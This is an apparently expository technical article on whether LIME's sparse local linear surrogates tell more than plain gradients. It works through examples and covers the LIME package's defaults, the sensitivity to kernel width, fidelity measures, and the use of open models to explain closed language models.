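# Local surrogate explanations with sparse linear models, and when a plain gradient is as informative

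## What a gradient and a local linear fit each say about one prediction

A local surrogate explanation is a small, readable model that approximates a large one near a single input. To explain why a classifier marked an e-mail as spam, someone can vary the e-mail, record how the classifier's output changes, fit a linear model to those records, and read its weights as reasons for the decision. The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). People often apply LIME to neural networks, but a network's gradient already gives a linear approximation near the input. This raises the question of whether the fitted model provides any more information.

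The model being explained, f, takes an input and returns one number, such as the probability that the input is spam. The instance x is the input whose prediction needs explaining. Its features x₁, x₂ and so on are the numbers that make it up, such as pixel brightnesses in a photograph, word counts in a document, or age and income in a loan application. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant, so it is easy to see how changing one feature changes the total. It is sparse when at most K of its weights are nonzero, for some small K.

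The possible explanations depend on whether f is a black box and whether it is differentiable. A black box is a model that outsiders can use only by submitting inputs and reading outputs. A differentiable model's output has a well-defined slope in every direction at the instance. Neural networks are differentiable almost everywhere, except at the kinks of common building blocks such as the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

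### The gradient as the slope of a plane

The plain gradient is the list of partial derivatives of f at the instance, one for each feature. Each is the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone moves by a tiny amount. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cat classifier and one pixel with the colour values (232, 216, 231). If raising the first value to 233, with the rest of the picture unchanged, lowers the cat score from 96.5% to 96.4%, the derivative for that value is roughly minus 0.1 percentage points per step. Repeating this for every pixel would take one run of the network per pixel, plus one for the original picture. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all the derivatives in a single backward pass from the output through the layers.

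A function of two features shows what these numbers mean together. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the instance (1, 1). The output there is 1. The partial derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals 1, and the other is 1 by the same reasoning. Picture the output as a height above the (x₁, x₂) floor. The function is then a curved surface, and the flat sheet that touches it at the instance with the same slopes is the tangent plane:

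x₁x₂ ≈ 1 + 1·(x₁ − 1) + 1·(x₂ − 1)

At (1.1, 1.1) the plane has height 1.20 and the true output is 1.21. At (0, 0) the plane has height −1 and the true output is 0. The error is exactly (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1), which is negligible near the instance and large far from it.

The same construction works for any number of features. If h is a small change to the instance, with h₁ the change in the first feature and so on, then

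f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + (∂f/∂x₁)·h₁ + (∂f/∂x₂)·h₂ + … + (∂f/∂x_d)·h_d

This is the first-order Taylor approximation. Its right-hand side is a linear model with the partial derivatives as weights, so the gradient is itself a local surrogate that requires no fitting. No other linear function matches f as closely in the immediate vicinity of x. Mucsányi and colleagues add that this linear model is not guaranteed to be sparse. For an image with 150,000 pixel values, it has 150,000 weights.

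### Tiny changes and changes of a chosen size

A gradient describes how infinitely small changes to the instance affect the output. A local linear fit describes the effect of changes of a chosen size and kind, because the person making the fit selects which variations of the instance to run through the model and how to weight them. LIME usually creates these variations by removing words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph.

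The gradient and the local linear fit can differ greatly even on a simple model. Take a classifier that computes the score 4x₁ + 2x₂ and converts it to a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). At the instance (1, 1) the score is 6 and the probability is 0.9975. The curve is almost flat there, so the gradient is tiny, yet setting both features to zero would lower the probability to 0.5. Saturation is this flattening of an output near its maximum, which leaves features that matter with almost no gradient. The table gives four measures of the two features. The linear fit in the third row gives equal weight to the four inputs made by keeping each feature or setting it to zero.

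| Measure at (1, 1) | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient of the probability | 0.0099 | 0.0049 |
| Fall in probability when this feature alone becomes zero | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Weight in a linear fit on the four on/off inputs | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from (0, 0) | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Every row ranks x₁ above x₂, and every row is correct about the changes it covers. But a reader who used the gradient to predict the effect of removing x₁ would be wrong by a factor of twelve, partly because the probability saturates. The gradient of the score is (4, 2) everywhere, which is one reason to differentiate the score a network computes before its final sigmoid or softmax. Differentiating the score does not help with flat regions inside the network.

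The disagreement disappears for a model that is linear throughout. Its gradient is the same at every point, and the effect of setting a feature to zero is the weight multiplied by the feature's value. The plain gradient can be corrected in the same way, by multiplying each partial derivative by the feature's value, or by its difference from whatever value stands for "absent". This method is called gradient times input. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that the product makes sense as a contribution to a linear total but hides any feature whose value is zero. For example, if black is coded as 0, the product can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

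The SmoothGrad paper proposed averaging the gradient over many copies of the instance, each with random noise added. It found that the derivative for a single pixel could change sharply between two images that no human could tell apart, so the derivative at one point is a poor summary of its values nearby.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which average the gradient along the straight line from a reference input, such as a black picture, to the instance, and multiply that average by the difference between the two inputs. The scores add up exactly to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, Sarpong and Commey obtain ½ for each feature, which sums to the true output of 1, whereas gradient times input gives 1 for each, which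 sums to 2. If the reference is (1, 0) instead, the scores become 0 and 1, because only the second feature changes along the line.

Integrated gradients, in the last row of the table, use only gradients but come out close to LIME's fitted weights because they cover the same distance from "absent" to "present". In this example, then, the plain gradient differs from the fit mostly because it takes in a different range of inputs, and only slightly because it isn't fitted.

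### Gradients as explanations before LIME

Before LIME, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined the explanation of a single prediction as the gradient of the class probability at the instance, in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2010). Each entry's sign shows whether raising that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its absolute value shows how strongly.

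Their most demanding test, from drug discovery, used laboratory results on whether each of 6,512 chemical compounds causes mutations in DNA. They described each compound by counts of 142 molecular fragments, trained a smooth probabilistic classifier on 2,000 of the compounds, and computed a gradient for each of the other 4,512. When they ranked the fragments by average gradient, nine of the ten that chemists already knew to be harmful were near the top, with a mean rank of 19. Five fragments known to counteract harm had a mean rank of 138.

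The individual gradients contained information that the averages did not. Epoxides, one of the harmful groups, had positive gradients in almost all compounds containing them, except in steroids, where the gradients were slightly negative. This matches a 1983 report by chemists that steroids are immune to epoxides. The agreement is evidence about the classifier as much as about the explanation, since the gradient reflects whatever the classifier has learned. But it does show that a gradient can be readable and locally informative when there are 142 features, each with a name that means something to an expert.

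Baehrens and colleagues also described where the method fails. The class probability can peak at the centre of a cluster of points, making the gradient there zero even though one of the features decides the class. Second derivatives can then show which feature matters, but not in which direction. Baehrens and colleagues concluded that no derivative helps where the probability is flat over a whole region.

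For classifiers that return only labels and so have no slope, they fitted a smooth surrogate and took its gradient. The surrogate was a Parzen window classifier, which estimates the class at a point from the labels of the points around it. In their illustration, a narrow window followed the classifier most accurately but gave zero vectors in the interior of each class, a wider one gave vectors pointing towards the other class, and one that was too wide gave some vectors pointing in the wrong direction. Gradient explanation therefore involved a surrogate, and a choice of its width, from early on.

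Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to large image classifiers. They started from a linear model, where the size of each weight defines the importance of its pixel. Because a deep network is too non-linear for this to apply directly, they replaced it with its first-order Taylor approximation at the given image and used the weights of that approximation. In the resulting saliency map, each pixel's brightness is set by the largest absolute derivative among its three colour values. Computing the map takes one backward pass.

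To check that the maps were related to the object, they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, although the network had not been trained on any boxes. The error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on boxes, and 50.0% for their own fully supervised entry a year earlier. The maps therefore contained information about where the object was. But Smilkov and colleagues called the match with regions that a person would pick out "rough at best", and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches saliency maps but warns that they tend to be noisy.

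### What LIME held against the gradient

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that the gradients used by Baehrens and colleagues capture a similar idea of locality. But they argued that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, nobody can be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can see every weight. A gradient vector therefore "may or may not be interpretable", depending on its length and on whether its entries stand for anything a person recognises. They added that the gradient is close to zero for confident predictions, which is again saturation. LIME makes explanations easier to understand by limiting them to K weights on words or image patches.

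The LIME experiments did not settle whether a plain gradient is as informative for differentiable models, because the gradient they tested came from a Parzen approximation of the classifier. In one experiment, the researchers trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any review and counted how many of those words each explanation recovered. LIME recovered over 90%. The approximation's gradient recovered far fewer, which they attributed to the difficulty of approximating the original classifier in so many dimensions. But one of the two classifiers was a sparse logistic regression, whose exact gradient is its weights times a constant. Multiplying that gradient by the word indicators would have identified every one of the words without any sampling.

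The other classifier was a decision tree, for which a local fit is clearly more informative than a gradient. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a feature exceeds some threshold, and its output stays constant until the result of a test changes. A random forest averages many such trees, so its output is also piecewise constant. The gradient is zero wherever the output is constant and undefined where it jumps. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input doesn't help, because the gradients being averaged are zero. A linear fit on variations large enough to cross the jumps does register them, and it needs only black-box access. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on random forests of 1,000 trees.

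For a differentiable neural network, by contrast, the gradient gives the tangent plane with little computation. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the LIME fit as close to taking the gradient, only sparser, but keeping only the gradient's K largest entries also makes it sparse. It is therefore unclear what fitting another plane adds.

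## How the sparse linear fit is made, step by step

LIME fits its linear model to the original model's outputs on thousands of altered copies of the instance. Someone must first choose which parts of the instance can be removed, what replaces them, how much each copy counts in the fit, and how many parts the explanation can include. Each choice affects the fitted weights, and computing a plain gradient requires none of them.

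### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an instance x as the solution to a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the model and g is a candidate explanation from a family G of simple models. The family could contain decision trees or rule lists, but Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models. L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. "argmin" means the g that minimizes their sum.

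The explanation and the model take different inputs. The model reads the instance in its original form, such as an array of pixel values. The explanation reads a short list of on/off features, each of which is 1 if a part of the instance is present and 0 if it is missing. In this form the instance itself, written x′, is a row of ones. A variation z′ has some of those ones changed to zeros, and it corresponds to an ordinary input z that the model can process, such as a sentence with words deleted. A linear explanation with d on/off features computes

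g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + … + w_d z′_d

The 2016 formula leaves out the constant w₀, but the software includes it. The mismatch L is a weighted sum of squared errors over all the variations:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The factor π_x(z) is the weight of a variation, which depends on its distance D from the instance:

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

A variation identical to the instance has weight 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The width σ sets how quickly it falls. If σ is small, only variations close to the instance influence the fit, while a very large σ makes all variations count almost equally.

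Ribeiro and colleagues use Ω as a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights, though in principle it could trade accuracy against simplicity. Ω is zero if at most K weights are nonzero and infinite otherwise, so an explanation with more than K nonzero weights is never chosen, however well it fits.

### From the instance to a list of weights

The procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the instance into parts that a person can recognise, and give each part an on/off feature.
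2. Create N variations by switching off a random selection of parts. The number of parts to keep is also random, so some variations are almost intact and others are almost empty.
3. Turn each variation back into an ordinary input, run the model on it and record the output.
4. Calculate each variation's weight from its distance to the instance.
5. Select K features with the Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to exactly zero.
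6. Fit a linear model to those K features by weighted least squares, and report its weights.

Only the third step uses the model, and it needs only the model's outputs, so LIME works on black boxes. The other steps can largely be replaced with alternatives. *FAT Forensics* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Flach, 2019) presents a Python toolbox that splits surrogate explanations into separate modules, so that users can replace the sampler or the linear model. Feature selection and weighting are optional in this toolbox.

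The Lasso is a shortcut for choosing the K features. Finding the best K exactly would require fitting a separate model to every possible set of K features, and a document with 100 different words has about 17 trillion sets of ten words.

### What the Lasso does

The Lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) adds a cost for the size of the weights to the usual squared error:

weighted squared error + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

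The penalty grows by λ for each unit a weight moves away from zero, starting from the first small step. A feature therefore keeps a weight of exactly zero unless using it would reduce the squared error at a faster rate than λ. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights instead. The square of a small number is much smaller than the number itself, so the ridge penalty on a tiny weight is almost nothing, and ridge rarely sets a weight to exactly zero.

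To find K features, the program starts with a λ large enough to make every weight zero, then lowers it gradually until K features have nonzero weights. The Lasso's penalty makes these weights too small, so LIME discards them and fits the chosen features again without the penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues call this combination K-Lasso. It is fast, but it isn't guaranteed to find the K features with the smallest possible error.

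### A worked example with three words

Suppose a classifier judges whether a review is positive, and the review consists of the words "superb", "moving" and "film". Let a, b and c be 1 when the respective word is present and 0 when it is absent. The probability of a positive review is

f = sigmoid(−2 + 4a + 4b + 0c)

where sigmoid is another name for the logistic function. The classifier likes "superb" and "moving" equally and ignores "film". With three words there are only eight variations, so no random sampling is necessary. The table lists them all, together with the linear fit that results from giving them equal weight.

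| superb (a) | moving (b) | film (c) | Model | Linear fit | Model minus fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.998 | 1.159 | −0.161 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.998 | 1.159 | −0.161 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.720 | +0.161 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.720 | +0.161 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.720 | +0.161 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.720 | +0.161 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.119 | 0.280 | −0.161 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.280 | −0.161 |

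Each word is present in half of the variations, and its presence is uncorrelated with the presence of the others. In this situation the least-squares weight of a word is simply the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For "superb", that gives

(0.998 + 0.998 + 0.881 + 0.881)/4 − (0.881 + 0.881 + 0.119 + 0.119)/4 = 0.939 − 0.500 = 0.439

"Moving" has the same weight by symmetry. The two averages for "film" are both 0.720, so its weight is 0. A least-squares fit passes through the averages. The average output is 0.720 and each word is present half the time, so the constant is w₀ = 0.720 − 0.439/2 − 0.439/2 = 0.280.

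A general formula gives the same answer. Garreau and Mardaoui proved in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (2021) that with many samples and a very large width, a feature's weight approaches twice the difference between the average output with that feature on and the overall average. Here that is 2 × (0.9392 − 0.7196) = 0.439.

With K = 2, the explanation has to drop one word. If the squared error is averaged over the eight variations, the Lasso gives "superb" and "moving" zero weight until λ falls below 0.22, and 0.439 − 2λ each after that. "Film" never gets a nonzero weight, because including it does not reduce the error. If the program stopped at λ = 0.1, the two Lasso weights would be only 0.239, and the final least-squares fit would restore them to 0.439. With K = 1, the choice between "superb" and "moving" would be arbitrary, because the model treats them identically.

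The explanation then gives "superb" and "moving" a weight of 0.439 each. It correctly identifies the words that matter and shows that they matter equally. But for the full review, the model gives 0.998, while the fit gives 0.280 + 0.439 + 0.439 = 1.16, which is too large to be a probability.

The reason is that either word is almost enough by itself. Adding "superb" raises the probability by 0.762 when "moving" is absent, but by only 0.117 when "moving" is already there. The weight of 0.439 is the average of those two effects, and neither is close to it. Someone who took the weight as the effect of deleting "superb" from the full review would expect the probability to fall to 0.56, when it actually falls to 0.88. (The gradient at the full review, about 0.01 for each word, errs in the other direction: it is far too small.)

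### What the software does by default

Most people who use LIME run the Python package, which differs from the 2016 description in several ways. According to the package's documentation, the default fit is ridge regression, and the Lasso is one of several options for choosing features. If the user asks for six features or fewer, the package adds them one at a time. If the user asks for more, it fits a model with all the features, keeps those with the largest absolute weights, and fits again with only those.

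The ridge penalty does almost nothing to make the explanation sparse. The package's fitting function, *explain_instance_with_data()*, sets the penalty to 1, which is tiny compared with the squared errors of thousands of variations. In the three-word example, this penalty would shrink the weights from 0.439 to 0.293 with only eight variations, but with 5,000 in the same proportions, the weights would stay at 0.439 to three decimal places. Sparsity therefore comes from feature selection, or from fitting every feature and showing only the largest weights.

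The package treats text, images and tables differently:

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature is on when | The word is present | The patch is unchanged | The value is in the same quarter of the data as the instance's |
| When it is off | All copies of the word are missing | The patch has its mean colour | The value comes from another quarter |
| Number of variations | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
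| Distance | Cosine | Cosine | Euclidean |
| Width | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Features in the explanation | 10 | All fitted, top 5 shown | 10 |

For each variation of a text, LIME draws a number between one and the number of distinct words in the document, then deletes that many distinct words at random, removing every occurrence of each (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). This suits a classifier that only counts words. If the classifier uses word order, the user can set the package to treat each position separately and replace deleted words with a placeholder. The kernel width is 25 in the code, rather than 0.25, because the code multiplies the cosine distance by 100.

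To explain an image, the package first divides it into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Its default method, quickshift, groups pixels that are close in both colour and position. Garreau and Mardaoui explain that each superpixel has an independent 50% chance of being switched off in each variation of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues turned the switched-off patches grey, but the package fills each with its own average colour unless the user chooses another. Once the package has a weight for every superpixel, it usually highlights the five with the largest positive weights.

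For a classifier with many classes, LIME fits a separate linear model for each class. Ribeiro and colleagues show this with a photograph that Google's Inception network labelled "electric guitar" with probability 0.32, "acoustic guitar" with 0.24 and "Labrador" with 0.21. With K = 10, the explanations highlighted different patches for each label. The one for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which suggests why the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one.

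There is no obvious way to switch off a number in a table, such as age or income. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the LIME package handles this. The package divides each column's values into four bins that each hold a quarter of the data. A feature is on if the variation's value is in the same bin as the instance's, so the explanation refers to ranges, such as "feature 3 is between 1.5 and 7.8". To create a variation, the package picks one of the four bins at random for each column, then draws a number from a bell curve cut off at that bin's edges.

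This procedure ignores where the instance lies inside its bins. Two people in the same bins on every column get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model's slope differs sharply between them. The procedure also draws each column independently, so it can produce combinations that never occur in real data. Users can turn the bins off, but the package then draws values around the average of the training data unless they also set it to sample around the instance.

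### How local the fit is

The default weights can be worked out from the cosine distance. For text and images, Garreau and Mardaoui show that the weight of a variation depends only on the fraction t of features that are off:

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2 × 0.25²))

The software's formula has a 2 in the denominator that the original lacks. The weight is 0.98 with 10% of the features off, 0.50 with half off, and 0.02 with 90% off. The weight doesn't depend on which features are off, so removing a dog's face counts as no bigger a change than removing a patch of sky of any size.

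For images, hardly any variations are close to the original. If a picture has 72 superpixels and each has a 50% chance of being missing, about 95% of the variations will have between 38% and 62% of their superpixels missing. The fit therefore describes how the model responds to pictures with roughly half their content missing. The weighting changes this only slightly, because there are almost no lightly altered pictures to give more weight to.

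The default for tables is even less local. A row that differs from the instance in every bin has a weight of exp(−1/(2 × 0.75²)) = 0.41, however many columns there are, compared with 1 for a row that matches it in every bin. Garreau and von Luxburg give a slightly larger width for the package, √(0.75 × number of columns), which would make the weight 0.51.

The choice of width can change the explanation substantially. Weighting the eight reviews by the default text formula, instead of equally, gives these results:

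| | Equal weights | Default width of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of "superb" | 0.439 | 0.266 |
| Weight of "moving" | 0.439 | 0.266 |
| Weight of "film" | 0 | −0.005 |
| Fit for the full review (model: 0.998) | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| R-squared | 0.79 | 0.62 |

The weights of the two useful words fall by 40%, because the fit now counts reviews more heavily when the other useful word is still present. "Film" receives a small negative weight although the model does not use it. The weighting makes the features slightly correlated, and the linear fit uses "film" to correct some of the error from fitting a straight line to a curve. Selecting only two features would remove "film".

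Changing the width can even reverse a word's apparent effect in a real document. When Mardaoui and Garreau varied the width for one document, the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive weight above 0.2. They knew of no principled way to choose the width and considered the default unsatisfactory in many respects. The lack of a principled choice is a serious weakness if the user has no particular neighbourhood in mind, because each sign is correct for its own width.

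### What the local error and R-squared tell the user

Ribeiro and colleagues recommend estimating how faithful each explanation is, meaning how well the linear fit predicts the model's outputs on the variations, and showing the estimate to the user. The package returns two numbers that help estimate faithfulness.

The user can compare the fit's prediction for the unaltered instance with the model's. The difference is the local error at the instance, which in the example is 0.16 with equal weights and 0.05 with the default width. A large error is a clear sign that the fit describes the instance poorly, but a small one is weaker evidence that it describes the instance well, because a plane can match the model's prediction there and still have the wrong slope.

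The other is R-squared, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the fit reproduces:

R² = 1 − (weighted squared error of the fit) / (weighted squared error of always predicting the average)

R² is 1 when the model is exactly linear in the on/off features over the variations tested, and 0 when the fit predicts no better than a constant. With equal weights, the three-word fit has an average squared error of 0.0260, compared with 0.1224 for the constant, so R² = 1 − 0.0260/0.1224 = 0.79.

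A fit can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on the other. Moving from equal weights to the default width cut the error on the full review by two thirds but lowered R-squared from 0.79 to 0.62. The narrower weighting puts most of the weight on reviews with similar, high probabilities, so there is less variation to explain and the remaining errors are large relative to it. A low R-squared can therefore mean that the model is strongly curved or that its output hardly changes in the neighbourhood.

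R-squared can also overstate the quality of the fit, since the package computes it on the same variations used for the fit. With 1,000 equally weighted variations and 100 superpixels, a linear fit to random noise would have an R-squared of about 0.10 on average. Computing R-squared on new variations would remove this bias.

A simpler check is to make the change the explanation describes. The documentation for ELI5, a Python library with its own version of LIME for text, gives an example using a message about kidney stones. With the highlighted words deleted, including "kidney", "stones" and "medication", the classifier gives medicine a probability of 0.376 and Christianity 0.414, which the documentation describes as a large change. This confirms that the highlighted words mattered together, but it does not test the individual weights, and the three-word example shows how misleading those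 can be.

### Causes that the features cannot express, and strong curvature

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of sparse linear explanations. One is that the on/off features may not be able to express what the model responds to. Their example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone belongs to the whole picture, so no list of patches can describe it.

The replacement value affects how this failure would look. If missing patches turn grey, the "retro" score may fall steadily as more of the picture loses its tone. A linear fit could then have a high R-squared, with weights that reflect little more than the size of each patch. If missing patches take on their average colour, as they do by default, a sepia patch stays sepia. The model's output might then hardly change, leaving weights near zero even though the tone decides the label. Garreau and Mardaoui point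 out that any patch that closely resembles its replacement can have a weight close to zero, even when the patch is important. R-squared can't show whether the features are the right ones, because it only measures how well they predict the output.

The other limit is that a model may be highly non-linear even near the instance, and then no sparse linear model is faithful. Garreau and Mardaoui studied an extreme case, a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape extends over p superpixels, and switching off any one of them breaks it, each gets a weight of about 1/2^(p−1). For five superpixels that is about 1/16, although removing any one of them from the original picture changes the output from 1 to 0. The weights are this low because a random variation rarely keeps the other four superpixels, so removing the fifth usually makes no difference.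 If all the variations count equally in the fit, R-squared is 5/31, or about 0.16, so a user who looked at it would have reason to distrust the explanation.

A linear fit can misrepresent even a fairly simple boundary if the samples are unevenly distributed. Sokol and colleagues show this with two classes shaped like interlocking crescents. Near their chosen point, an almost vertical line would separate the classes well, but the uneven data tilted the fitted line. Weighting nearby samples more heavily could correct the tilt, though they think weights that work in general are hard to find. A small decision tree followed the boundary more closely, and its explanation consisted of conditions on the feature values instead of feature weights.

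## Why the fit is used on models whose gradient could be computed

People fit LIME to neural networks for several reasons, and a gradient can meet some of the same needs. Sometimes they can't get the gradient because the model runs on another company's servers or part of the program has no gradient. Sometimes they could compute it but want an explanation that is easier to read. Others choose LIME because it is well known and already in their software. The table pairs each substantive reason with the gradient-based alternative that takes the least computation. The log-odds of a class are the logarithm of the ratio between its probability and the probability of the alternatives.

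| Reason for using LIME | Cheapest gradient-based alternative | Does it meet the need? |
|---|---|---|
| The model only answers queries | Use the gradient of a similar open model | Only where tests show that the two models respond alike |
| Part of the program has no gradient | Start the gradient after that part | Usually for tokenising, not for retrieval |
| The reader wants words or image regions | Add up gradient times input over each one | Yes |
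| The reader wants a short list | Keep the K largest sums | Yes |
| The gradient of a confident prediction is near zero | Differentiate the log-odds | Often |
| The question is about removing something | Multiply the gradient by the size of the change | Only if the model is nearly linear over that change |
| A neural network must be compared with a forest | None | No |

### Models that only answer queries

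Companies that sell access to language models usually keep the weights private, so customers cannot run backpropagation even though the model is differentiable. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls methods that need only inputs and outputs the only viable option for models such as GPT-4o. These methods are expensive, because explaining 50 predictions with 1,000 variations each takes 50,000 queries, which the paper prices at more than $100 for GPT-4o.

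A customer could instead take the gradient of an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and assume that the closed model relies on the same parts of the input. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how far open models can explain closed ones. They ran five open models themselves, four from the Qwen 2.5 family and one small Llama model. They reached six others only through an online interface: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models.

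Their main test used BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each of 3,270 prompts, they recorded a model's log-odds for one answer over the other. They then removed one sentence at a time, 27,516 in all, and recorded how much the log-odds changed. They compared two models using r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a linear function of the other's reproduces.

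| Open model compared with closed model | Median r² | Lowest to highest pair |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | 0.669 | 0.097 to 0.845 |
| Effect of removing a sentence | 0.404 | 0.031 to 0.555 |

The models therefore agreed more about the answers than about which sentences mattered. Across all eleven models, the median r² for the effect of removing a sentence was 0.451. This was well above the 0.175 from shuffling the effects, but well below the 0.913 or more from measuring the same model repeatedly. Agreement was much weaker for single words, at 0.168.

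Models agreed on answers partly because they got the same questions right. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose correct answer was "true", the median r² was 0.498 for the log-odds and 0.428 for the effects of removal. For questions whose answer was "false", they were 0.407 and 0.429. A user who picks an open model because its answers match the closed model's may therefore learn little about whether its explanations match.

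The averages also hide large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used the largest Qwen model to guess which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing by word overlap. On the other two thirds, it was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts where its guesses about GPT-4o were reliable.

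This study compared the effects of removing text and did not compare gradients. An open model's gradient might not match how that model responds to a removal, and the closed model might respond differently from the open one. Similar internal workings among open models don't guarantee that they predict a closed model's responses either. The open models' attention patterns, which control how a language model combines information from different parts of a text, were very similar, with a median r² of about 0.9, but in a typical pair they explained less than 1% of the variation in a closed model's removal effects.

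Liu and colleagues report more encouraging results from running LIME on small open models. They first tested, on up to 50 inputs, whether a small model's explanations were at least 90% as faithful as those made by querying the large model. They then used the small model only on inputs where both models gave the same answer, and queried the large one for the rest. This cut the cost of explaining GPT-4o by up to 88%.

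The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Liu and colleagues measured how often the linear fit predicts GPT-4o's answer on altered inputs. A fit can do this well without giving each word the right weight, especially if the answer rarely changes. Their practical test also concerned larger pieces of text, namely the worked examples that people put in a prompt to show a model what to do. They removed the least important examples while keeping at least 90% of GPT-4o's performance. On chemistry questions, explanations from a small model let them remove 41% of the examples, compared with 49% for GPT-4o's own explanations and 29% for random removal. (The explanations came from Kernel SHAP, a relative of LIME that weights the variations differently.)

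An open model can therefore give useful hints about which sentences or examples influence a closed model, but it is weak evidence about single words. Neither study tested an open model's gradient, the alternative that takes the least compute.

### Programs with steps that have no gradient

A neural network is often only one part of a longer program. Before a language model reads a text, a tokeniser cuts it into numbered pieces called tokens. The network then converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Gradient methods start from the embeddings because token numbers cannot vary continuously. This is usually enough, because each embedding belongs to a token that the reader can see.

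Retrieval is a harder case, where a program searches a collection of documents and passes the best matches to the language model. A small change to the search query either leaves the selected documents unchanged or swaps one for another, so no useful gradient runs from the answer back through the search. The gradient can show which retrieved passages affected the answer, but not why the search chose them. Sorting ages or incomes into bands before they reach the model causes the same problem. LIME avoids it by running the whole program again for each variation of the input.

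A step after the model can also block the gradient. To explain answers to open-ended questions, Liu and colleagues generated a new answer for every variation and measured how close its meaning was to the original's. Choosing the new answer's words is a series of discrete steps, which blocks the gradient even for an open model. A common alternative is to hold the original answer fixed and differentiate its log-probability. This measures something slightly different, since a model can become less likely to use the original wording while still giving an answer with the same meaning.

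### Words, regions and short lists

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue that explanations should be able to use different features from the model's, such as words instead of embeddings. LIME does this with on/off features, but a gradient can also be converted into scores for words or regions.

Suppose S is the group of input numbers that make up a word or an image region, and replacing the group changes each xᵢ in it to bᵢ. The first-order Taylor approximation estimates how much the output falls:

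f(x) − f(x with S replaced) ≈ Σ over i in S of (∂f/∂xᵢ)·(xᵢ − bᵢ)

The right-hand side is gradient times input, summed over the group. Computing this sum for every group and keeping the K largest in absolute value gives a grouped, truncated gradient. Like a LIME explanation, it is a short list of signed weights on words or regions, but it takes one backward pass and no sampling.

The scores can describe removal only if each derivative is multiplied by xᵢ − bᵢ. Adding up the plain derivatives over an image region would show the effect of raising every pixel value in it by the same amount. Adding up their absolute values would stop positive and negative derivatives from cancelling, but would favour large regions.

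Captum, Meta's open-source library for explaining PyTorch models, already does part of this. For language models, its gradient class adds up the scores within each token's embedding to give one score per token. It does not accept longer phrases as features, although its LIME class does. Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution* shows why phrases matter, using a prompt about a man who lives in Palm Coast, Florida. The tokeniser splits "Palm" into two pieces that mean little alone, and even the whole word is only half of the city's name. But a user can add the scores of the tokens in "Palm Coast", so this limit comes from the software and not from the gradient.

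One reason to use the fit is to get a short list, as in Captum's *LIME to Inspect Image & Text Classification*, which explains why a ResNet, a standard image classifier, labelled a photograph "television". The tutorial divides the photograph into four regions. Ordinary linear regression gave all four some weight, while the Lasso removed the chairs and the border and kept the television. The tutorial argues that regions are more intuitive than pixels and that the Lasso filters out minor influences. Both reasons concern how the explanation is presented, and the ResNet's gradient was available. Summing the gradient over the same four regions would also give a short list, though not necessarily the one that a sparse fit selects.

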